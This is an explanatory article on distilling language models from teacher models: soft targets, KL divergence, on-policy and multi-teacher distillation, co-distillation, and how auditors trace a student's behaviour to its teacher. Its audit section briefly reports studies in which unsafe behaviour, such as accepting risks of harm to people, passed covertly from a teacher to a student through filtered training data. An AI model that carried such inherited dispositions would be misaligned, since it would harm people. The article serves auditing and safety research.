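# Training smaller AI models from larger teacher models, and auditing the results

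## What a student model learns from a teacher model

Distillation means training one machine-learning model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). The student is usually the smaller model and the one the developer releases, because a small model answers faster and costs less to run. A developer can finish training the teacher before starting on the student, or train both at the same time (co-distillation).

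An outside evaluator often has access to little besides the student model. The developer may have kept the teacher private or never named it, even though some of the student's behaviour may come from it. How far anyone can trace that behaviour to the teacher depends on what the student learns from the teacher during training.

### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which the text so far is "so long and thanks for", and the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To write text, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and predicts again.

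To compute the probabilities, the network first produces a raw score for each token, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A function called softmax then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities are all positive and add up to 1.

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine which logits a given text produces. Large models have billions of them. In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts each token in turn across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. A number called the loss measures how bad the predictions are. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This is close to 0 when the probability is close to 1, and grows as the probability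 falls. The training program then computes the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and changes every parameter slightly to reduce the loss.

Post-training turns the pretrained text predictor into a model that answers questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still trains with a cross-entropy loss, but on instructions paired with suitable responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The reward may be based on people's preferences between answers, or on an automatic check that the answer to a maths problem is correct. Developers use distillation in both pretraining and post-training, so a released model may have had a different teacher at each stage.

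### Hard and soft targets

In ordinary pretraining, the student learns from a hard target, in which one token is correct and all the others count as equally wrong. A teacher can instead supply a soft target, which is its full set of probabilities over the possible next tokens.

Suppose a training text reads "She poured the tea into the", the next word is "cup", and the vocabulary has only three words. The teacher's logits are 4 for "cup", 2 for "mug" and 0 for "sink".

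| Next token | Teacher's logit | Hard target | Soft target, temperature 1 | Soft target, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 4 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| mug | 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| sink | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Temperature is a number that divides every logit before the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the logits unchanged. A temperature of 2 turns the logits 4, 2 and 0 into 2, 1 and 0, which keeps the tokens in the same order but makes their probabilities more even.

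The hard target records only that the writer put "cup". The soft target also shows that "mug" would have been a reasonable continuation and that "sink", about seven times less likely than "mug", would have been a poor one. Without a teacher, a student would need to train on many sentences about tea to learn the same proportions. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), the paper that gave the method its name, illustrates this with an image classifier. Given a picture of a BMW, the classifier will assign a very low probability to "garbage truck" and a far lower one to "carrot", and the ratio between these tiny probabilities reflects how the classifier generalises.

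If the teacher is almost certain of its answer, it may give the other classes probabilities of one in a million or one in a billion, which barely affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature to make these probabilities large enough to affect training. The student trains at the same high temperature, then uses a temperature of 1 after training.

There is also a statistical argument for soft targets. Another writer might have put "mug" in that sentence, so the hard target depends partly on who happened to write the text, while a good teacher's probabilities average over such chance differences. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces this argument to work from 2021 and concludes from it that the best teacher is the model whose probabilities come closest to the true ones, which is not necessarily the most accurate model.

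All of this requires access to the teacher's probabilities. If a developer has only the teacher's text, each token in it becomes a hard target instead of a soft one, and distillation becomes ordinary supervised fine-tuning, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

### The mixed loss

Students commonly learn from both kinds of target at once. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, write the combined loss for pretraining as

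loss = (1 − α) × language-modelling loss + α × distillation loss

The language-modelling loss is the cross-entropy on the actual next token. The distillation loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at each position, averaged over the text. The coefficient α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two losses. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary pretraining, while setting it to 1 makes the student learn from the teacher alone, which Lu and Liu found to be generally worse than a mixture. Hinton and colleagues had also kept the correct answers in the loss, at a considerably lower weight than the soft targets. They reasoned that a small student usually cannot match its teacher exactly, and that it helps if the student's errors lean towards the correct answer.

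The distance in the second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For teacher probabilities p and student probabilities q it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(i) × log( p(i) / q(i) )

where the sum runs over all possible tokens i. It is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere and positive otherwise, and it generally changes if p and q swap places, which is why some methods deliberately reverse the order.

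In the tea example, only the distillation term distinguishes a perfect copy of the teacher from a student that swaps the probabilities of "mug" and "sink". Such a student gives "cup" 0.87, as the teacher does, but gives "sink" 0.12 and "mug" 0.02. Its language-modelling loss is 0.14, the same as a perfect copy's, because that loss depends only on the probability of "cup". Its KL divergence from the teacher is 0.20, whereas a perfect copy's is 0.

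Hinton and colleagues multiplied the soft-target term by the square of the temperature, and the reason lies in the gradient. In their set-up the hard-target term always stays at temperature 1, so a change of temperature affects one half of the loss and not the other. Raising the temperature T weakens the soft-target gradient twice over. Since T divides every logit, a given change in a logit has only 1/T of its former effect. And since high temperatures push both distributions towards equal probabilities for everything, the difference between teacher and student also shrinks, again by roughly a factor of T. For a student logit z, a teacher logit v and N possible tokens, the gradient at high temperature is approximately

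(z − v) / (N × T²)

Multiplying by T² cancels the shrinkage, so that an experimenter can try several temperatures without also changing how much the teacher counts.

For the student that confuses "mug" and "sink", the gradient on the "mug" logit is 0.0060 in size at temperature 10 and 0.0016 at temperature 20, so doubling the temperature cuts it to about a quarter, as the formula predicts. The approximation is poor at low temperatures. Between temperature 1 and temperature 2, the same gradient only falls from 0.10 to 0.08, so multiplying by four overcorrects. Scaling by the squared temperature is still the convention, according to *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026). Lu and Liu trained their language models at temperature 1, where the factor is 1 and has no effect.

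### From the 2006 paper to the 2015 paper

Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil published an earlier form of distillation in 2006 under the name model compression. They trained a single small model to fit the predictions of an ensemble, a group of models whose averaged predictions are more accurate than those of any one member but take a lot of computation. Hinton and colleagues credited this work and presented their own method as a generalisation of it. By their account, the earlier group avoided the problem of tiny probabilities by training the student to match the teacher's logits directly, minimising the squared difference. If each model's logits average to zero, the high-temperature gradient above is, up to a constant, the gradient of that squared difference, so distillation at very high temperatures is equivalent to matching logits.

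Their first experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A large network trained with several aids to generalisation, including images shifted by a pixel or two, made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network trained on the correct labels without those aids made 146. When the same small network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets at temperature 20, it made 74. The small network was not trained on shifted images, so the benefit of the shifting must have reached it through the teacher's probabilities.

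They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on its 1,010 threes. Most of these errors occurred because the bias for the class 3, a constant that the network adds to that class's logit, was far too low. When the researchers raised it by 3.5, the student misread only 14 of the threes, getting 98.6 per cent right. They chose 3.5 because it gave the best result on the test set, so that figure is somewhat inflated. Even so, the student had learned the shape of a 3 without any threes in its training images, from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to pictures of other digits.

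The paper also reported a test on a speech-recognition model of the type behind Android voice search. A single model classified 58.9 per cent of short audio frames correctly, an ensemble of ten reached 61.1 per cent, and a single student trained from the ensemble reached 60.8 per cent.

Researchers dispute whether students improve because they learn information from the teacher. Soft targets also act as a regulariser, discouraging the student from becoming overconfident about its training data, and this can help whatever the targets contain. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) tested this in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* with more than 4,000 image, audio and text models. For comparison, they trained some students on a dummy target that gave every class the same probability and so held no information about the teacher. These students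 frequently had the largest gains in accuracy. Students trained on a teacher's outputs resembled their teachers more closely in some settings, but often only marginally, and higher temperatures reduced the resemblance.

A dummy target could not have taught a network to recognise a digit missing from its training images, so the MNIST result is still a case of real transfer. Mason-Williams and colleagues undermine the inference that a better score shows transferred knowledge. They also found that where transfer was substantial, the student's agreement with its teacher rose more on inputs the teacher got wrong than on inputs it got right. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, since two competent models already agree on most correct answers and have little room to agree more. The finding is useful to an auditor either way, because shared mistakes are better evidence of a connection between models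 than shared correct answers. However, their text models were tiny networks trained on a small collection of Shakespeare, and how well the result carries over to large language models is an open question.

### Pruning and quantization

Distillation is one of several ways to get a small model from a large one. Two others, pruning and quantization, alter the large model but leave most of its parameters recognisable. Pruning removes some parameters or sets them to zero, and quantization stores them with less precision, for example as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers. Distillation trains another model, the student, on the outputs of the large model, the teacher. The student may have a different architecture and need not share any parameters with the teacher.

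Developers also combine these methods. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) describes a procedure that prunes a model in rounds and uses distillation to recover the lost accuracy. Many students also start from another developer's pretrained model. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models, made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on R1's answers. Each of the six got its original parameters from one model and its later training text from another. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) distinguishes tests for shared descent among parameters from tests for which model wrote the training responses. A test for shared parameters would connect DeepSeek's small models with Qwen or Llama but could miss R1.

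### What an auditor can ask of a student

An auditor can investigate the most direct question, how the student behaves, by giving the student tasks and recording what it does. This requires access only to the student, and the results hold whether or not it had a teacher, but they cover only the situations the auditor tested. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that unsafe habits can pass to a student through filtered training data. It recommends testing the behaviour of both teacher and student in ambiguous scenarios. If the teacher is private, outsiders can test only the student.

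A second question is whether the developer used a teacher and, if so, which one. Identifying the teacher is called teacher attribution. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had far more success measuring how the student's probabilities for candidate teachers' text had shifted since an earlier saved version of the student, called a reference checkpoint, than checking which candidate's text the student found most probable. The simpler check was unreliable because some text is easy for any model to predict, whoever wrote it. Besides the student, auditors therefore need candidate teachers to compare and preferably a version of the student from before the suspected distillation.

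The third question is whether a particular behaviour came from that teacher. Identifying the teacher does not settle this, because the student could have acquired the behaviour from its original pretraining, other data or a later round of reinforcement learning. Tang and Yen (2026) could answer the question in *Imprinting* because they built the teachers themselves. They trained one copy of a model to accept risks of harm to people and another to avoid them, had both answer the same ordinary reasoning questions, and kept only correct answers. A student trained on the first copy's answers later avoided the harmful option in 31 per cent of test scenarios, compared with 59 per cent for a student trained on the second copy's answers. The students had the same starting model and training procedure, so the gap must come from the teacher. Tang and Yen also trained control students, which learn in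 the same way but from a teacher without the trait, in this case the unaltered model. An auditor who has only a released model would have to train a control student, which requires access to a suitable teacher and a fair idea of the developer's training recipe.

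## Three ways to produce the teacher's signal

In distillation, a developer can train the student on an ordinary corpus, text the teacher generated, or text the student generates during training. Researchers call the first two options off-policy distillation and the third on-policy distillation. The choice determines how much access to the teacher the developer needs, what the run costs, and where an auditor might later find evidence of the teacher.

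### Matching probabilities on existing text

To use the mixed loss, the developer runs the teacher over a corpus. Because the text already exists, the teacher can process a whole passage in one forward pass (a single run through the network), which is much more efficient than writing the passage token by token.

The *Distillation* guide for MaxText, a model-training library, distinguishes online from offline runs. In an online run, the teacher runs alongside the student at every training step, so the hardware has to hold both models. The teacher is normally fully trained and frozen, although Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick from a teacher that was still in training. In an offline run, the developer runs the teacher once, saves its outputs and trains the student on them. This suits very large teachers, and developers who want to train several students from the same outputs.

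Saving every soft target in full is impractical. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the soft targets for a trillion tokens of text would take up 128 petabytes (128 million gigabytes) with the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3. A method known as top-K saves only the K most probable tokens at each position. This biases the student, because training scales the saved probabilities up until they add to 1 and pushes all the others towards zero. In the tea example, saving only the top token would give "cup" a probability of 1, turning the soft target back into a hard one.

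Anshumann and colleagues measured the damage from saving only the teacher's top tokens by pretraining students with 300 million parameters from a teacher with 3 billion. The final loss was 2.81 for a student with no teacher and 2.75 for one trained on the teacher's full probabilities. Saving the top 12 tokens gave a loss of 2.87, which is worse than no distillation, and it took 300 tokens to bring the loss down to 2.76. Students were also overconfident when few tokens were saved.

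The remedy was to draw tokens at random from the teacher's distribution and save how often each one came up. "Sink" would then appear in about 1.6 per cent of draws, so over many positions the student trains on unlikely tokens at roughly the right rate. About 12 distinct tokens per position were enough to match the loss from training on the teacher's full probabilities. Training from the saved samples was about 10 per cent slower than ordinary pretraining, but 1.7 to 2.6 times as fast as distilling from full probabilities.

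For all of this, the developer needs the teacher's probabilities for many tokens at each position of a text they choose, which usually means having the teacher's weights (its parameters). MaxText's trainer also requires both models to have the same vocabulary, since otherwise the entries in their two lists of probabilities would not refer to the same tokens.

The teacher wrote none of the training corpus, so an auditor who read all of it would find no sign of the teacher. An offline run produces a file of saved probabilities, which the auditor can examine if the developer kept it. Without that file, the evidence is in the student, whose probabilities should be unusually close to the teacher's. A shared vocabulary is consistent with this kind of distillation but proves little, since developers often reuse one another's vocabularies.

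### Fine-tuning on text the teacher wrote

In distillation through text, the developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, discards the poor answers, and fine-tunes the student on the rest. DeepSeek's six small R1 models are the best-known example. They learned from about 800,000 samples, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

DeepSeek had assembled those samples while training R1. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the company sampled answers from a checkpoint late in a reinforcement-learning run and kept the good ones. Roughly three quarters of the final mix were reasoning problems and one quarter general queries. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the non-reasoning material drew on fine-tuning data from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. Much of the text described as "distilled from R1" therefore came from a predecessor of the publicly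 released R1, so an auditor who compares the students only with the released model is using a slightly wrong teacher.

DeepSeek reported that the distilled students did better than small models it tried to train directly with reinforcement learning. The Qwen students with 7 and 14 billion parameters scored 55.5 and 69.7 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, according to *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post by the American AI company Thinking Machines. Distillation may have done better because reinforcement learning can only reward solutions the model already finds some of the time, whereas a teacher can show it solutions it would never have tried.

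The developer needs only text from the teacher, so any model with a public interface can serve. Some owners hide their model's reasoning and show only the answer, but *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) describes a workaround that asks the teacher for a brief solution and then for expansions of it. The paper treated DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 as black boxes, without using their weights, logits or hidden reasoning.

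Text is easy to get, but producing it takes a lot of computation because the teacher has to write every token. Thinking Machines estimated that, for 400,000 maths and reasoning prompts, writing the answers with a 32-billion-parameter teacher took more than twice as much computation as training an 8-billion-parameter student on them. Once someone has published the answers, other developers can reuse them without generating them again. Thinking Machines used OpenThoughts-3, a public collection written by Alibaba's QwQ-32B. A developer who downloads such a collection may never have queried the teacher, in which case the teacher's owner has no record of that developer.

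This method gives an auditor much more to read than probability matching does, because the training set contains the teacher's sentences. The student may pick up the teacher's phrasing and habits. Thinking Machines cites earlier work in which students learned a teacher's style and confidence but not necessarily its accuracy.

Text from a teacher can reach a student without deliberate distillation. DeepSeek said that some web pages used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3 contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that the base model might have learned from those models indirectly. It also said it had not intentionally added synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of pretraining. An auditor who finds traces of OpenAI's models in a student would therefore need more evidence to tell whether the developer distilled them deliberately or the traces came from web pages.

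### The order of the KL divergence

Both off-policy methods push the student to cover everything the teacher might write. On-policy distillation usually swaps the two distributions in the KL divergence, which ranks imperfect students differently.

Suppose the text so far is "At breakfast she drank a cup of". The teacher gives equal probability to "tea" and "coffee" and a small probability to "gravel". Student A spreads its probability evenly over all three words, while student B almost always writes "tea".

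| | tea | gravel | coffee | KL(teacher ‖ student) | KL(student ‖ teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Student A | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Student B | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL, from teacher to student, weights each word by the teacher's probability. The teacher gives "coffee" a probability of 0.49 and Student B gives it only 0.02, so this one word adds 0.49 × log(0.49 / 0.02), or about 1.57, to Student B's total. Student A has a lower total, even though it writes "gravel" a third of the time.

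Reverse KL, from student to teacher, weights each word by the student's probability. Student B hardly ever writes "coffee", so that term has a weight of only 0.02 and little effect. Student A is now penalised for "gravel", which adds 0.33 × log(0.33 / 0.02), or about 0.94. *Muted Distillation* (2026) explains that reverse KL penalises a student for putting probability where the teacher does not, but not for dropping options that the teacher covers. Researchers call this mode-seeking.

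The order matters when the student is too small to copy its teacher exactly, or when training stops early. In those cases, a teacher may have two habits and the student may learn only one. If a student lacks some characteristic behaviour of a suspected teacher, this is weaker evidence against a connection between them when the developer used reverse KL.

### Scoring text the student writes

A student trained only on its teacher's text has little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. If it makes an early error that the teacher would never make, the rest of its answer continues from text unlike anything in its training, and further errors follow. Reinforcement learning avoids this by letting the model write its own answers, but the reward is typically one number for the whole answer, which does not show where the answer went wrong. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer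 and the teacher scores every token in it.

The score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for the token minus the logarithm of the student's. The student that swapped "mug" and "sink" gives "sink" a probability of 0.117, while the teacher gives it 0.016. If this student writes "sink", the score is about −2, and training makes the word less likely in that context. If it writes "mug", the score is about +2. "Cup" scores 0 because both models give it the same probability. The average score over what the student writes is the negative of the reverse KL, so raising it brings the student closer to the teacher.

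Thinking Machines illustrated the scoring with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, whose answer is zero because the ice melts. The student treated it as arithmetic. The tokens that began misleading lines of reasoning received the heaviest penalties, while the wrong final answer received none because it was entirely predictable from what the student had already written.

Throughout training, the developer needs the teacher's probability for each token the student writes. Getting it requires either the teacher's weights or a service that returns probabilities for submitted text, such as the function Thinking Machines used to query its teacher. A service that returns only generated text is not enough. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) assumes the weights are necessary, and estimates that using R1 as a teacher would take at least one additional high-end server.

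On-policy distillation leaves an auditor the least to read because the teacher writes no text. The training records contain the student's own answers and the teacher's scores for them, and even the prompts may reveal little about what the student learned. In one experiment, Thinking Machines trained a teacher from a base model with reinforcement learning, then distilled the teacher back into that base model using a single prompt, a calculus question about a limit. After 5,120 scored attempts at that question, the student approximately matched the teacher on AIME 2024.

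### What on-policy distillation costs

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) contains the cost comparison that other developers repeat most often. Alibaba trained six smaller Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, with larger Qwen3 models as teachers. The students first learned from answers written by the teachers. They then wrote their own answers, and training brought their logits closer to those of a teacher with 32 or 235 billion parameters. For the 8-billion-parameter model, Alibaba also tried reinforcement learning from the same starting point, using only maths and coding queries.

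| Training of Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024, average score | AIME 2024, solved within 64 attempts | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-written answers only | 55.0 | 90.0 | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 90.0 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 93.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation produced a better model than reinforcement learning, with about a tenth of the GPU hours. It also raised the share of problems the student could solve at least once in 64 attempts, which reinforcement learning did not. But the saving depends on already having a good teacher, and the 1,800 hours do not appear to include the reinforcement learning used to train the teacher. Leaving this out is reasonable for a company like Alibaba, which was going to train the large model anyway. A developer who had to build a teacher just for distillation would save much less.

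Thinking Machines compared on-policy distillation with further training on teacher-written text. Its student, Qwen3-8B-Base, had reached 60 per cent on AIME 2024 after training on teacher-written answers to 400,000 prompts. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised its score to 70 per cent. The company estimated that reaching 70 per cent with more teacher-written text would require about 2 million prompts and 9 times as much computation, or 30 times as much if the computation used to write the answers is included. The 9-fold saving is closer to 18-fold when measured in GPU hours instead of arithmetic operations, because scoring runs efficiently in parallel.

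These multiples are uncertain because Thinking Machines never ran the 2-million-prompt comparison. It extrapolated from the smaller run, and the trend might have flattened. The company also calculated the compute for a 32-billion-parameter teacher, although it used an 8-billion-parameter one, which worked slightly better. This overstates the compute distillation used, so the errors need not all favour the method.

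### Specialist teachers the same size as the student

Qwen3 uses the familiar pairing of a large teacher and a small student. In 2026, several leading developers used on-policy distillation for a different purpose. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), their teachers are usually the same size as the student and copied from the same base model, each with extra training in one subject.

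Reinforcement learning on one skill tends to damage a model's other skills. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a remedy called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Xiaomi first fine-tuned a general model, then trained separate specialists from it in areas such as coding, search, mathematics and safety. Finally, the student answered prompts from each area while the specialist for that area, acting as its teacher, scored its tokens. By default, Xiaomi combined these scores with ordinary rewards for good answers, so the student did not learn only from its teachers at this stage.

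The merged student roughly matched its best teacher on most of the 12 tests Xiaomi listed. Its AIME 2025 score rose from 89.3 to 94.1, just above the maths specialist's 93.9. Xiaomi claimed that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain, but its results include exceptions. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, the student scored 45.4 and its teacher 51.7. The student's creative-writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2.

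DeepSeek went further in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), replacing its mixed reinforcement-learning stage entirely with distillation from more than ten specialists. Using more teachers need not add much computation to scoring. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a merger of twelve specialists in which each prompt goes to exactly one of them, so the amount of scoring depends on how much the student writes.

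It is less clear how closely the student must resemble its teachers. *MOPD* (2026) tested this by taking a specialist maths teacher derived from the same model as the student and replacing it with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a stronger model with a different distribution. Training became unstable. In the variant that matched several candidate tokens at each position, training collapsed around step 18, and two benchmark scores ended below 1, compared with about 52 and 65 under the related teacher.

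NVIDIA ran into a milder form of the problem with *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), whose teachers had gone through different fine-tuning from the student. To address this, the company briefly fine-tuned the student on text from each teacher's training data before distillation. The student then scored 46.7 on GDPval, a test of office work, compared with 35.3 without this warm-up and 49.5 for the teacher. Alibaba likewise trained its students on teacher-written answers before the on-policy stage. If developers usually do this when the teacher and student differ much, an auditor has some reason to look for teacher-written text even when the developer describes the method as on-policy.

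The warm-up did not help everywhere. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, NVIDIA's student improved only from 25.6 to 26.7 while its teacher scored 32.1, so distillation closed about 17 per cent of the gap. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair, it closed 88 per cent. NVIDIA's explanation is that a teacher can only score what the student writes, so it has little chance to reward the right line of reasoning if the student almost never attempts it.

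Nemotron 3 Ultra also shows that a student's teachers may themselves have learned from other models. NVIDIA built its general reasoning teacher partly by fine-tuning on science, maths and coding solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A habit of DeepSeek's model could in principle have passed to that teacher and then to the released student. For the office-work teacher, NVIDIA wrote only that "a strong model" had produced the example work, and the student trained directly on some of those examples during the warm-up. Although NVIDIA published an unusually detailed recipe, readers still cannot identify every model whose text was used to train the student.

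Developers also disagree about how much of the teacher's distribution to use. The most common choice, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), is to score only the token the student wrote, which requires one number from the teacher per token. DeepSeek found the resulting gradients too noisy and instead compared the two models' distributions over the full vocabulary. That involves more than 100,000 logits per position, so rather than store them, DeepSeek saved the teacher's final internal state and recomputed the logits when needed. Recomputing them requires the teacher's weights.

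In NVIDIA's preliminary tests, by contrast, matching more of the distribution did worse on some tasks. *MOPD* reports little difference between single-token scoring and matching several candidates when the teachers are close relatives of the student. In *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026), matching several candidates worked better for distilling 4-billion-parameter specialists into a 0.8-billion-parameter document-reading student. This is one of the few multi-teacher cases where the teachers are larger than the student. Extra detail from the teacher probably helps where its probabilities are reliable and hurts where the student has written something the teacher would be unlikely to write, but nobody has tested this across all these set-ups.

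Specialist teachers of this kind make an outside audit difficult. The developer typically keeps them private, so they won't be on the auditor's list of candidate teachers. Even if the auditor had access to one, they would expect it to strongly resemble the student without any distillation, because both started from the same parameters. The auditor also can't tell from a model's family name whether it had such teachers. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two models released together, and only Super went through multi-teacher distillation.

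### A model as its own teacher

In self-distillation, the teacher is another version of the student, or the same version with more information. Its most common use is to restore skills that later training has damaged. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal company documents and chat data. This raised the model's score on questions about the company from 18 to 36 per cent, but lowered its instruction-following score from 85 to 79 per cent. Thinking Machines then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on general chat prompts. The instruction-following score recovered to 83 per cent, and the score on company questions rose to 41 per cent.

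*GLM-5* (2026) applies the same idea to a large released model. Its Chinese developer, Z.ai, trained the model through several stages of reinforcement learning, then used the final checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers to restore abilities that later stages had weakened. Other developers include the student among its own teachers to keep it from drifting. In Nemotron 3.5 Super, four specialists supplied 90 per cent of the mix, and the student, serving as an anchor, supplied the other 10. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 used a frozen snapshot of the student as the teacher for prompts on which the specialists would have pushed it towards unfamiliar outputs.

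The teacher can also be the current model with a hint in its prompt. Hugging Face describes how the software company Cursor used this method to train its coding model, Composer 2.5. Cursor inserted a description of the desired behaviour into the model's context, then trained the model without this hint to match the probabilities it produced with the hint. Afterwards the model behaved as if the hint were in its context.

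Hints can also do harm. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) gave the copy of the model acting as teacher information such as the solution to a maths problem. Across five reasoning models, accuracy on competition maths fell by up to 17 per cent relative to its starting level. A teacher that has the solution may give poor guidance on how to search for one.

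Teacher attribution is almost useless with a hinted self-teacher, because the teacher is the model itself. The new behaviour came from whoever wrote the hint, and the hint appears neither in the released model's instructions nor in any text the student wrote. To trace the behaviour, an auditor would need the developer's training records or a checkpoint from before the hinted training.

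## Co-distillation, where teacher and student train at the same time

In co-distillation, the teacher is still training while the student learns from it, unlike most of the teachers described so far. Developers use the term for two different arrangements. In the first, several equal models train side by side and each learns from the others. In the second, a large model that is still training supplies targets to a small one but learns nothing from it. Most published experiments test the first arrangement, while the best-known released model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, was trained using the second, with a much larger teacher.

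### Equal models that teach each other

Anil, Pereyra and colleagues (2018) named codistillation in *Large Scale Distributed Neural Network Training Through Online Distillation*. They wanted a way to use more hardware once the usual method, splitting each batch of examples across many processors and combining the gradients, stopped speeding up training. When they trained a language model on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 128 GPUs worked best and 256 brought no improvement. So they used the second 128 to train another copy of the model and had the two copies learn from each other.

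At first, each copy trains alone on the correct answers. Predictions from a barely trained model make poor targets, and copies that imitate each other too early lose the differences that make them useful to one another. After this initial period, each copy's loss gains a second term:

loss for model i = loss on the correct answer + distance from the other models' average prediction

This is a form of the mixed loss, with the average of the other models as the teacher. If there are only two copies, each is the other's teacher.

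The predictions can come from old checkpoints. Each group of GPUs periodically saves its model, and the other group loads the latest saved version and computes the predictions itself. Exchanging checkpoints every 50 steps worked well, while gaps of 100 or 250 steps made learning slightly worse. Old predictions do far less damage than old gradients, because a probability of 0.87 for "cup" means the same thing whichever version of the network produced it, while a gradient goes out of date as the parameters change.

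On Common Crawl, the co-distilling pair matched the best error of the 128-GPU run in half as many steps, then improved on it. On ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, the researchers added the distillation term after 3,000 steps, and the model reached 75 per cent accuracy after 5,250 steps in total, against 7,250 for ordinary training. Co-distillation used twice as many GPUs on Common Crawl, so halving the steps did not halve the computation, but the extra GPUs could not otherwise have shortened the run.

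Anil and colleagues also tried the older method of training an ensemble and then distilling it. The two-model ensemble took 18,000 steps and the student another 9,000, for a total of 27,000. Co-distillation reached roughly the same error after about 10,000 steps.

Some of this benefit could have come from the regularising effect of soft targets, which Mason-Williams and colleagues later tested with dummy targets. Anil and colleagues checked by replacing the other model's predictions with a uniform distribution, and then with the overall frequency of each token. Co-distillation beat both. When both groups of GPUs trained on the same text, co-distillation did only slightly better than ordinary training, but the gain was much larger when each group had a different random part of the archive. Each model must have been using the other's predictions to learn about text it had never seen. An auditor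 with a complete list of one model's training data would therefore still be missing some of what it learned from.

Co-distillation also made training more repeatable. Two networks trained in the same way can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. On a dataset of clicks on online advertisements, the predictions of two separately trained networks differed by 0.029 on average. With co-distillation, the difference between two training runs was 0.019, about 35 per cent less.

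Anil and colleagues expected co-distillation to bring only a minor gain in quality over well-tuned ordinary distillation in practice, and were more interested in the faster training.

### Mutual teaching between unequal models

A 2017 paper by Ying Zhang and colleagues, *Deep Mutual Learning*, had described a similar algorithm and reported a gain in quality. One of its experiments trained a large network and a small one on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The small network reached 70.7 per cent accuracy when the two trained together, and 69.5 per cent when it learned from a large network that was already trained.

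Anil and colleagues repeated the ordinary distillation and got the same 69.5 per cent with a teacher that classified nearly all its training images correctly. Such a teacher has overfitted, so its probabilities on those images add little information beyond the correct labels. When they used a different checkpoint of the teacher, ordinary distillation also reached 70.7 per cent. The apparent advantage of co-distillation in this case came from a poor choice of teacher checkpoint for the comparison.

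*Co-training and Co-distillation for Quality Improvement and Compression of Language Models* (2023) tested mutual teaching on two versions of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. The larger model had six layers, the smaller had four, and both were trained from scratch. The paper compared two-way teaching with teaching only from large to small. Learning from the small model raised the large model's average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, by 1.88 points. The small model benefited in turn, scoring 77.94 after 10 passes through the data and 79.12 after 20, compared with 77.46 and 78.39 under one-way teaching.

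The paper's main claim is that the small model beat a large model trained alone by 1.66 points, but its results table gives 79.12 and 78.06, a difference of 1.06. The table has only one score for the large model, so it is unclear whether the large model had trained for as long.

Co-distillation may need a longer run before it outperforms training from a finished teacher, because its teacher starts out poor. On one of the tasks, judging whether sentences are grammatical, the co-distilled student scored 35.0 after 10 passes, while a student of a finished teacher scored 40.9. After 20 passes, the co-distilled student was ahead, 46.2 to 41.0. Co-distillation also took more compute here. Training both models together for 10 passes took 3 GPU-days, compared with 2.3 for training the teacher first and then the student.

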